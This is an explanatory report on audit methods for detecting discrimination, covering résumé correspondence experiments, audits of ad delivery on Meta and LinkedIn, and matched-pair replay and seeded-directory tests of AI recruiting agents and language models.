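For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names.

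The ratio between those rates is 0.92, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, compared with 0.67 in the earlier experiment. The difference in percentage points shrank much less, from 3.2 to about 2. Employers contacted far more applicants of both races in the later experiment, so a similar number of lost contacts affected the ratio less.

Companies also varied widely around this average. Most showed only mild discrimination, but the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and these accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

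The average was even less informative for sex. Employers contacted men and women equally often overall, but some companies favoured men and others women. The gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, compared with 1.9 points for race.

The race gap was much smaller at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers. It also varied little between the outside software systems that ran the companies' hiring sites, which suggests that screening algorithms were not the main cause. Neither finding is much evidence about language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) later ran a version of the experiment on them.

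### How much evidence exposes one employer?

A regulator may want to know whether a particular employer discriminates, and an auditor may want to know whether a particular agent does. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, studied how few applications are enough to tell. They used data from an earlier experiment in which Nunley and colleagues sent four résumés to each of 2,305 job listings. In Kline and Walters's main model, about 17% of the jobs discriminated against Black applicants, and at those jobs a white applicant's odds of a callback were more than 50 times those of a similar Black applicant.

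They then used Bayes' rule:

P(discriminates | callbacks) = P(callbacks | discriminates) × P(discriminates) / P(callbacks)

Here "callbacks" means the pattern of replies from one job, and P(discriminates) is the share of all jobs that discriminate. The smaller that share is, the more likely it is that a suspicious pattern is due to chance. The regulator therefore needs evidence about many employers to estimate that share before judging any one of them.

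When an employer calls back both of two white applicants for a job and neither of two Black applicants, one paper's main model gives a 62% chance that the employer discriminates. Another method in the paper, which makes fewer assumptions, puts the chance at 85% or more. These figures conflict, so either the model is too simple or sampling error has pushed the second figure up.

The 2020 working-paper version shows what would happen if a regulator investigated only jobs with at least an 80% chance of discriminating.

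| Applications to each job | Discriminating jobs investigated | Other jobs investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white, 2 Black | almost none | almost none |
| 5 white, 5 Black | about 7.5% | under 0.2% |
| 5 weaker white, 5 stronger Black | about 10% | under 0.2% |

If employers discriminate in filling 170 of 1,000 jobs, the regulator, sending five applications from each group for each job, would correctly investigate about 13 of those 170 and wrongly investigate no more than two of the other 830. It would miss the remaining 157 or so. One reason is that many employers don't reply to any of the ten applications, which leaves almost no evidence either way.

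A regulator could catch more discrimination by relaxing the standard of evidence, but the usual significance test is a poor way to do so. With only four applications per job, a test at the 1% level would flag jobs with as little as a 33% chance of discriminating, and most of the resulting accusations would be wrong.

The ten-application result depends on discriminating employers strongly favoring one group. Ten messages might expose an AI agent that answers nearly everyone in one group and no one in the other, but detecting a gap of 20 percentage points would take about 100 messages from each group, as in the earlier sample-size example. The 17% figure comes from human employers, and the share of AI agents that discriminate could be quite different.

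The calculation also treats the replies as independent. Kline and Walters checked this in experiments with up to eight applications per job and found no clear sign that one application affected the reply to another. An agent that remembers earlier messages might let them affect its later replies, especially if it notices that the messages are nearly identical.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

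In the early 1990s, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that careful matching can still give misleading results. Researchers can match testers only on the qualities they know about. Employers may also care about hidden qualities, such as a tester's manner in an interview or an ability that a résumé doesn't show. Even if two groups are equal on average in these hidden qualities, one group may vary more than the other.

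Suppose hidden quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in groups A and B, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 in A and 1.5 in B. An employer ignores group membership and accepts everyone above a single threshold.

| Position of the bar | Group A passes | Group B passes | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit above the mean | 15.9% | 25.2% | −9.3 points |
| One unit below the mean | 84.1% | 74.8% | +9.3 points |

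Group B does better than group A under a high bar because more of its members are far above average, and worse under a low bar because more of its members are far below average. The measured gap therefore changes sign depending on where the bar is set, even though the employer's rule is neutral.

The qualifications researchers give their applicants affect how much hidden quality an applicant needs to pass. If the visible qualifications are excellent, an applicant needs little. Two teams could therefore test the same neutral employer, one with strong applicants and the other with weak ones, and reach opposite conclusions.

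The objection applies differently when the applicants are fictitious. Human testers have hidden qualities, but a fictitious résumé has no person behind it. If an employer treats otherwise identical résumés differently because it believes that one group varies more, it has used the name to make the decision. Kline, Rose and Walters note that American law generally prohibits this even when the employer acts on a belief about productivity rather than dislike. A gap in treatment is therefore still evidence of disparate treatment, but its size and direction may differ for applicants with better or worse qualifications.

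### Neumark's correction

In 2012, the economist David Neumark proposed a way to separate bias from unequal spread. It requires an experiment in which the quality of the applications varies. The model is:

P(callback) = Φ[(βx + γ − c) / σ]

Φ converts a score into the share of a normal distribution below it. Here x is the quality of the résumé, β is the value the employer puts on that quality, c is the threshold, γ is the bias, and σ is the spread of hidden quality. The analyst sets γ to 0 and σ to 1 for group A, then estimates both for group B.

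Researchers can estimate the spread because a better résumé makes less difference to a group whose hidden quality varies more. In the example below, group B again has a spread of 1.5, but the employer now also subtracts half a unit from everyone in it. An average member of group A is one unit below the bar with the weaker résumé and one unit above it with the stronger one.

| | Weaker résumé | Stronger résumé |
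|---|---|---|
| Callbacks, group A | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Callbacks, group B | 15.9% | 63.1% |
| Score, group A | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score, group B | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| Score, group B, multiplied by 1.5 | −1.50 | 0.50 |

The scores are the callback rates converted back into standard deviations. The better résumé raises the score by 2 in group A and by 1.33 in group B, so the analyst estimates that group B's spread is 2 / 1.33, or 1.5, times group A's. Multiplying group B's scores by 1.5 puts them half a unit below group A's for both résumés, which is the true bias. An experiment with only the weaker résumé would have found no gap.

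The correction depends on three assumptions. The résumés must vary in something that affects callbacks, hidden quality must be roughly normally distributed, and employers must give both groups the same credit for the same qualifications. The third is the most doubtful. An employer who skims applications with Black-sounding names would also respond less to good qualifications, and the analyst would mistake that inattention for a greater spread in hidden quality. If several qualifications vary, the analyst can check whether each implies the same spread.

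Bertrand and Mullainathan's results show how much the measure of quality matters. Résumés they judged stronger raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding ones. Putting those figures into the formula implies that hidden quality varies 3.3 times as much among Black applicants as among white applicants, which is hard to believe.

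"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" also ranked part of its sample of résumés by predicted chance of a callback. Among résumés with white-sounding names, 13.60% of those above the median got callbacks, compared with 7.18% of those below it. For Black-sounding names, the rates were 8.60% and 5.37%. These figures imply that unobserved qualifications vary about 1.5 times as much among Black applicants as among white applicants. Callbacks were rare, so the bar was high, and a high bar favours the group with more variation. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the raw gap understates the bias. Neumark's fuller analysis of the same experiment also found discrimination against Black applicants.

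### What a name signals

A name can suggest social class, age, religion or immigrant background as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common among one race in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't perceive them as Black, even though they were distinctively Black in the records.

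The names used in the experiment also differed by class. Among white girls with those names, 91.7% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0% of Black girls. In the population, the figures were 83.9% and 70.2%, so the choice of names widened an existing gap.

If employers were reacting to social class, names associated with more educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race. They tended to receive fewer among both sexes of both races, though none of the correlations was statistically significant. Aisha, for example, had a callback rate of 2.2% and Latonya 9.1%, although far more of the Aishas had mothers who had finished high school. This is weak evidence, because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70. A better address also helped Black applicants no more than white ones, which would be surprising if employers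 mainly used the names to guess whether applicants were poor.

Kline, Rose and Walters used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and combined them with surnames to make about 500 full names. They found no significant differences between first names within each combination. This is consistent with employers reacting mainly to race and sex, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects of class. The results also apply most directly to people with racially distinctive names, so a Black applicant called Emily Walsh might have a different experience.

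Other signals have similar problems. To suggest sexual orientation, Kline, Rose and Walters listed an LGBTQ school club on some résumés. Since any club might make an applicant look sociable or busy, they gave other applicants a political or academic club for comparison. An auditor testing an AI agent needs the same kind of control, because a language model may associate a name or a club with many things besides the intended group.

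### The applicant always moves first

None of these experiments would detect a recruiter who answers every application fairly but, when seeking out candidates, writes only to people in group A. The housing testers began with an advertisement they already had, and Turner and colleagues say their study doesn't cover advertising practices that limit which homes people know about. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that newspapers are only one way to find a job and that they couldn't study hiring through social networks.

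Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, say that matched-pair experiments give a "thin slice" view of discrimination. Even after someone applies, most experiments look at only one step. They cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Jobs filled through personal networks are even harder to test, because there is no advertisement for a fictitious applicant to answer.

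To test outgoing choices, researchers would have to put matched profiles where the recruiter searches and see which ones it contacts. Unsolicited messages are much rarer than replies, so the experiment would have to be larger. With callback rates like those in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, researchers need about 1,100 applications per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between groups. If a recruiter writes to 1.5% of suitable profiles in group A and 1% in group B, the ratio is almost the same as in that experiment, but researchers need about 7,700 profiles per group.

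Silence from a recruiter would also be harder to interpret. An employer who receives a résumé has had the chance to read it, but a profile on a jobs site may never appear in the recruiter's search. The researchers would need to know which profiles the recruiter saw, or they could mistake the site's ranking for the recruiter's preference. Audits of online advertising have similar trouble separating the advertiser's choices from the platform's.

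Matched profiles can also compete with each other. If both appear in one search and the recruiter contacts only one, a preference just strong enough to break a tie will look like complete exclusion. A safer design would put one profile in each search, choose its group signal at random and compare results over many searches. The comparison would be less precise because jobs and rival candidates would differ between searches.

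A harder problem is that matching can remove the cause of the gap, so matched pairs can miss disparate impact even though they are good at detecting disparate treatment. In the earlier example, the agent searched the city using a job title that people in group B seldom use. Two matched profiles would both use that title or both lack it, so the search would treat them alike. The experiment would find no discrimination, even though suitable people in group B were much less likely to hear from the agent.

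Researchers could vary the job title separately from the name. They would create four versions of each profile, combining a name typical of either group with a job title typical of either group. If changing only the name affects the outcome, the recruiter is reacting to the name or something it suggests. If only the title matters, the search is more likely the cause, and the researchers would need data on how real people describe their jobs to work out how many people it excludes.

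Outsiders can test harmful actions less often. They can't file fake tax returns to see whom the tax agency audits, and a fake bank customer with suspicious transactions could waste investigators' time or break the law. The organisation using the system could run such cases through a copy that can't act on real people.

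## How have ad audits tested who receives an identical message?

In online advertising, the advertiser supplies a message and an audience, and the platform's algorithm chooses which members of that audience see the message. Researchers can buy ads like anyone else, so they can test the algorithm's choices from outside the platform. They have found large gaps by race and gender in who sees an ad, even when the advertiser treated everyone alike.

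### From an audience to the people who see the ad

An advertiser writes the ad, chooses an audience, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as getting clicks or reaching as many people as possible. Whenever someone in the audience opens the site, the platform holds an instant auction among the ads aimed at that person. Meta, which owns Facebook, ranks them by:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

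The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click for a job ad, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. If we ignore ad quality, the ad is worth 2 cents in an auction for a man and 1 cent in an auction for a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 1.5 cents, the job ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman.

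Predictions are only one source of skew. The advertiser may choose a lopsided audience, more men than women may be online that day, or rival advertisers may bid more for women. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of price by running one ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Over 55% of the people who saw the ad were men at very low budgets, and under 45% were men at high ones. An advertiser with a small budget could therefore miss many women just because they cost more to reach.

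### The same audience with different ads

Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and audience, to isolate the effect of the platform's predictions. Rival bids and users' habits therefore affected every ad equally.

An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, while the audience for an ad about cosmetics was over 90% women. The pictures caused most of this difference. When the researchers swapped them after six and a half hours, the gender mix reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at about the same rates as before.

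This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself. The researchers checked this by making stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so users saw only a white square. Among all US users, the invisible "male" pictures still reached a larger share of men than the invisible "female" ones, and both performed much like the visible versions.

The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Among housing ads, the estimated share of white users ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap homes for sale.

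Ali and colleagues drew conclusions only from differences between ads. A plain ad linking to Google, run alongside the housing ads, had about as large a share of Black users in its audience as the luxury rental ads did. Comparing audiences with the target list, which was half white, would therefore be misleading, even though it makes the 49% look normal and the 27% skewed. Black and white people on the list may have differed in how many had Facebook accounts or when they were online.

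They also didn't claim that every such difference was wrong. An ad for country music reached an 80% white audience and one for hip-hop reached a 13% white audience, which may reflect real differences in taste. Their results don't show how Facebook delivers lumber or housing ads in general, since they tested only their own ads.

### Working out who saw an ad

Facebook told advertisers the gender and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race from region, using North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded a list of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so they could count a viewer in Raleigh, for example, as white. About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen regions, whose race the researchers couldn't infer.

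With this method, a regional difference can look like a racial one. If people in Charlotte are more interested in luxury rentals, and all the Charlotte voters on the list are Black, an ad for them will seem to favour Black users. For the housing ads, the researchers also used a second list with the races reversed. They didn't do this for the job ads, so regional interests could account for some of the racial differences there.

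Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, did the same with gender on LinkedIn, which reported only the county. They listed men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half, and swapped the halves in some tests.

LinkedIn's reports left out any county where two or fewer people had seen an ad, which removed a large part of the data. In one test, an ad was shown 806 times. The researchers could attribute 241 of those showings to men and 233 to women, but not the other 332, so women's share could have been anywhere from 29% to 70%. The researchers assumed that the missing showings had much the same gender mix as the rest, which is plausible but impossible to check from the reports.

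### Separating qualifications from stereotypes

A platform could answer Ali and colleagues by saying that more men than women are qualified for lumber jobs. American employment law allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements. Imana and colleagues therefore advertised pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications but whose workforces had different proportions of men and women.

| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women |
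|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Car dealers: 17.9% of sales staff are women | Jewellers: 62% of sales staff are women |

If a platform delivers ads based only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same mix of men and women. If it has learned who usually does each job, the Domino's ad should reach more men than the Instacart ad.

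The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. All nine Facebook tests showed a significant gap in the same direction as the one in the existing workforce. Only one of the nine LinkedIn tests was significant, and barely so. An unbiased platform would produce at least one significant result in nine tests about 37% of the time.

The LinkedIn results are weaker evidence of fairness than the Facebook results are of bias. In the Domino's test with published counts, women made up 49% of the identifiable impressions for Domino's and 54% for Instacart (z = 1.6). With only about 450 identifiable impressions per ad, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was at least about 9 percentage points.

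The advertiser's objective mattered too. In the first tests, the researchers asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank but remained statistically significant in at least two of the three tests for each job. The advertiser's choice to seek applicants therefore can't fully explain the skew.

Comparing paired ads can't detect a skew that both ads share. If a platform showed both driving jobs to an audience that was 80% male, the test would find no difference between them. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they didn't know how many of the qualified people online were women.

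### The settlement with Meta

Ali and colleagues' findings became a starting point for a federal lawsuit, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024). In June 2022, the US government accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act through its choice of who saw housing ads. The two sides settled within a week. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the most the Act then allowed, and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* case page.

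The result was the Variance Reduction System. For each ad, it compares the people who saw the ad with the eligible audience, which means everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The eligible audience is a candidate pool, which few companies have had to measure. The comparison is:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible audience's impressions − group's share of this ad's impressions|

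Variance here means roughly the fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups to close the gap, not the usual statistical variance. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's impressions but the ad's impressions are 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. When the system finds a gap, it raises or lowers the ad's bids to bring the mix closer to the target.

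Meta has to keep only a certain share of housing ads within each limit. The table gives the required and actual shares for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the outside reviewer that Meta proposed and the government approved.

| Limit on variance | Required share of ads | Actual share, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
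| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, without data on individual users. Meta estimates race using BISG, which relies on surname and address, with a cut-off of 50%. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this cut-off but considered it reasonable.

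### What the targets leave out

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) identified three gaps in the settlement. First, it counts impressions instead of people. If an ad were shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its impressions would be evenly split between men and women.

Second, an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Using data on 2024 political ads, the researchers found that Meta could exempt about 79% of all impressions by leaving out the largest 19% of ads, as the 10% limit for race would allow. They had no evidence that Meta did this.

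Third, Meta can close a gap by showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other.

To test the system itself, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. None of the ads was for housing, because Meta might have rejected an unlabelled housing ad. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers didn't know Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average mix of people the labelled ads reached. Their result therefore shows that the system made different ads reach similar audiences, but their method would not detect a bias common to all the labelled ads.

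The labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. For a hair product ad that would normally reach mostly Black women, the system reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons.

The researchers tested a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Advertisers couldn't do this themselves for housing, jobs or credit in the United States, because platforms don't let them target those ads by demographic group, but Meta could do it for them.

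### Audits and rulings since the settlement

The settlement covered only housing. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but Imana and colleagues found that it had much less effect there. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. These figures come from only three runs of one ad, but they suggest that Meta applied a looser standard to ads outside the court's oversight.

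The system did not cover education ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) used ads for real schools and found racial discrimination in how Meta delivered them.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a state agency's Google search ads for small-business support. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but in 2024 the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. Google labels other users "unknown" and doesn't let advertisers target them directly. Dividing the budget between men and women would have excluded this group, who are more likely to be poor or non-binary. The researchers designed a split that included unknown users, which reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting everyone by gender.

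In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness placed real job ads with neutral pictures and wording on Facebook. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mainly to men and the ads for teachers mainly to women. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in 2025 that Meta's Irish company had discriminated by gender, but found no discrimination by age. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an Anadolu Ajansı interview from October 2026, a lawyer for the complainants said Meta had admitted using gender, among other data, to decide who saw which ads. France's equality watchdog also found unlawful discrimination in late 2025 and gave Meta three months to fix it. Neither body can enforce its findings as a court can.

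US court oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the court extended it, Meta was no longer bound by the targets after that date.

The audits and lawsuits have done little to improve the data that outsiders can get. In 2025, Meta still didn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw their ads or how its system had changed their bids.

### What carries over to AI agents

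An auditor who builds a balanced audience doesn't need the platform to list the people it passed over. A company testing a recruiting agent could similarly load a test database with 500 women and 500 men and record whom the agent contacts. If the log shows only each recipient's region, the company could put all the women in one region and all the men in another, then repeat the test with the regions swapped.

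Paired messages can also be used to audit agents. The company could ask one copy of the agent to recruit pizza drivers and another to recruit grocery drivers, with identical requirements and the same database. If the first copy writes to 30 women out of 100 people and the second to 55 out of 100, differences in the candidates' qualifications can't explain the gap. Separate copies are safer because a single agent might avoid writing to the same person twice.

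Unlike the ad researchers, the company also knows exactly who was available. If both copies write to 30 women and 70 men, the paired comparison finds no difference, but the selection rates are 6% for women and 14% for men. The auditor then has to check whether qualifications explain that gap.

Agents make far fewer choices than ad platforms, so the company may have to run each copy many times to detect a gap.

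Repeating a test is harder when the system remembers earlier runs. Imana and colleagues generally used a new audience for each test, in case the platform had learned from earlier ads who was likely to respond. An auditor can wipe an agent's memory between runs, but would then miss any bias that develops as the agent learns from replies, as happened in Wu and colleagues' hiring game. To find such bias, the auditor has to let the agent make a long series of choices, then restart it and repeat the whole series.

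An agent may write a different message to each person, whereas an ad stays the same, so an auditor of agents also has to compare the messages.

An audit's settings should match those used in practice. Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over a test in which Amazon's face-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. The testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that it recommended 99% for police work. If customers normally tell a recruiting agent to get as many replies as possible, an audit that tells it to reach as many people as possible could understate the bias, just as the gaps on Facebook shrank when the objective changed.

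## How can matched-pair tests be run on AI agents?

A company can copy its AI agent, show the copies two versions of the same person and repeat the test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. Two test designs take advantage of this. A replay test reruns the agent from a saved moment, changing only the detail that signals the recipient's group. A seeded-pool test adds matched profiles to the directory the agent searches and counts how often the agent picks each one. Most of the experiments described below used a simpler design, in which researchers gave a language model some applicants and asked it to judge them. They found gaps that were usually small and didn't always favour the same groups.

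### Replaying a single choice

Suppose a recruiting agent has read a nurse's profile and now has to decide whether to write to her. A replay test of that choice has five steps:

1. Save everything the agent has at that moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far, its memory, the data its tools can reach and the model's version and settings.
2. Make two copies, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B. Change the name everywhere, including in her email address and the agent's notes.
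3. Run the agent many times from each copy, with tools that can't reach real people.
4. Compare how often it writes to her and what it writes.
5. Repeat the test with other names and other saved choices.

If the agent writes to a person in 120 of 200 runs under one name and 90 of 200 under another, the rates are 60% and 45%, and the difference has a z-score of 3.0. Only the name differed, so the name caused the gap, although the agent may have reacted to something else the name suggests, such as social class, rather than to the trait being tested.

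The auditor needs many runs because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Morla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku gave a different score on about two-thirds of repeated identical calls. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, doesn't fully solve this. With the temperature at zero, three identical requests to one model still produced two different decisions.

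An auditor can therefore learn very little from a single pair of runs. In the nurse example, one run under each name would give different decisions 51% of the time, but two runs under the first name would also differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An auditor who reported only that changing the name reversed half of the decisions would mostly be describing random variation between runs.

The auditor also has to choose between running a few cases many times and running many cases a few times. For n cases with m runs per version, the standard error of the average gap is roughly:

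√[(variance of the true gap between cases + 2p(1 − p)/m) / n]

If an agent acts in 50% of runs and the true gap between the two versions of a case has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across cases, 2,000 runs spread over 20 cases estimate the average gap with a standard error of 3.2 points. Spreading them over 100 cases reduces the standard error to 2.4 points. Running one case many times is useful mainly when someone has complained about that case.

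Some shortcuts reduce the number of runs needed. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) recorded the model's probability of answering "yes" rather than sampling its answers. This works for one-word decisions if the provider reveals the probabilities. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave both versions of a case the same random seed, the number that starts the model's random draws, so that less of the difference between their results came from chance.

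For a conventional scoring program, two queries per decision may be enough. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes a tool that re-scores each person after setting every protected characteristic to the advantaged group's value. In a test on census income data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the tool ranked highest would have found 55% of the people harmed. The paper defines harm by the same re-scoring that the tool uses to find it, so the 55% figure is weaker evidence for the tool than it seems.

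### Seeding the directory

A replay test that starts after the search can't show whom the agent would have found. A seeded pool can, because the agent does its own searching:

1. Write a set of base profiles that vary in quality as real ones do.
2. Make two versions of each profile, identical except for the group signal.
3. For each run, fill a copy of the directory with one version of every profile. Choose the versions at random so that half belong to each group, and shuffle their order.
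4. Give the agent its usual task and let it search, open profiles and send messages inside the copy.
5. Count the people from each group whom the search returned, whose profiles the agent opened and whom it contacted.

Suppose the directory holds 60 profiles and the agent contacts 12 people per run. Over 100 runs, it sends 660 messages to group A and 540 to group B, so the selection rates are 22% and 18%. If the agent ignored the group signal, each group would receive about 600 messages, with a standard deviation of about 16. Group A's 660 is nearly four standard deviations above that, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

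The counts at each stage help locate the cause. If the search returns both groups equally but the agent opens more profiles from group A, it is probably reacting to something in the results list, such as the name. If the gap appears only after the agent opens the profiles, the auditor should look at what information the full profile adds.

It is usually better to keep the twins in separate runs, because an agent that sees two identical profiles may realise it is being tested or treat them as duplicates. The auditor can still compare them closely by running each directory twice and swapping every group label the second time. Each profile then faces the same competition in the same order under both labels.

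### What many steps complicate

The point to which the auditor restores an agent determines which biases the test can find. Suppose the agent wrote a harsh note about the nurse because of her name, and the auditor restores the agent to a point after it wrote the note. Both copies will contain the note, so the test will find no gap even if the note stops the agent from writing to her. If the auditor restores the agent to a point before it read her profile, the test will include the note's effect. The auditor can find where the gap begins by testing from several points.

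Paired runs also diverge. For example, one copy of the agent may open a profile that the other ignores, and the two then have different information. Both the name and chance contribute to these differences. The auditor should compare final results over many runs, since the individual steps may no longer correspond.

To rerun the agent, the auditor needs a frozen copy of the whole directory and a search tool that works on it, because the agent may run new searches that a recording of the original results wouldn't cover. If the agent normally waits for replies, the auditor also has to supply them. Sending the same scripted reply to every message keeps the comparison simple, but it removes any effect that a warmer message would have had on the recipient.

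Finally, the company may no longer have access to the same model. For some of their tests, Morla and colleagues could record only the model's general tier, because the software they used didn't return the exact version. If a log has the same gap, a rerun may test a different model from the one that made the original choice.

### Testing six groups at once

Auditors often compare several groups by the spread between the highest and lowest scores. That spread grows with the number of groups even if the agent ignores group membership, because each added group is another chance for an extreme score.

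Morla and colleagues calculated how much the spread between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of calls. If the scores for an unchanged profile follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average spread is 1.13σ for two calls and 2.53σ for six, which is 2.25 times as large. So if two identical calls differ by 4 points on average, six calls with different names will span about 9 points on average even when the names have no effect.

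An auditor who compared the 9 points with the 4 would wrongly conclude that the names mattered. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. The corrected method compares the spread across six groups with the spread across six identical calls. In their later data, 32 of 40 results were above the noise level with the uncorrected method, and 10 were with the corrected one. Many of those 10 came from a model that varied so little between calls that the ratio was unreliable.

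Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If an agent accepts an applicant in 10% of runs, two runs on the same application will disagree 18% of the time, and six runs will not all agree 47% of the time (1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶).

The corrected spread can still miss a small gap that is always in the same direction, so Morla and colleagues also used the shuffling test, which checks whether the same groups tend to score higher across many profiles.

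### AgentFairBench

For their AgentFairBench benchmark, Morla and colleagues used both methods to test four models: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 24 profiles for hiring, 12 for lending and 12 for emergency medicine, none of which contained demographic information. Each profile appeared under six kinds of name, for White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The models made 7,909 decisions in total.

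The researchers tested 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. Four, all in hiring, showed a significant difference between the groups. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. In one of the four, Sonnet accepted 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. But the widest gap between group averages in the study was 4.5 points, in a combination where Black men's names scored lowest and the difference narrowly missed significance.

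Despite the benchmark's name, each decision was a single call to a model. One prompt asked the model to imagine a panel of two reviewers, and another let it request more information, but no second agent or tool ran. The gaps didn't grow steadily as the prompts became more agent-like, but this is weak evidence about real agents, which can carry a bias from one step into the next.

### Why studies disagree about who is favoured

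Gao and colleagues ran the largest test of résumé pairs in this group. They gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings and asked for a yes or no on each applicant separately. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned a yes for only the White applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total. None of the newer models significantly favoured White applicants, and most significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B.

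The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for five of the models. A minus sign means the model favoured Black applicants or women.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

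Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, perhaps because developers changed how they train models to behave well. But only one of the models they tested dates from 2023. Tamkin and colleagues had already tested another model from that year, Claude 2.0, on 70 kinds of decision and found that it favoured women and non-white people. The effect was weaker when only names indicated race and gender. The developer's training choices may therefore matter more than the model's age.

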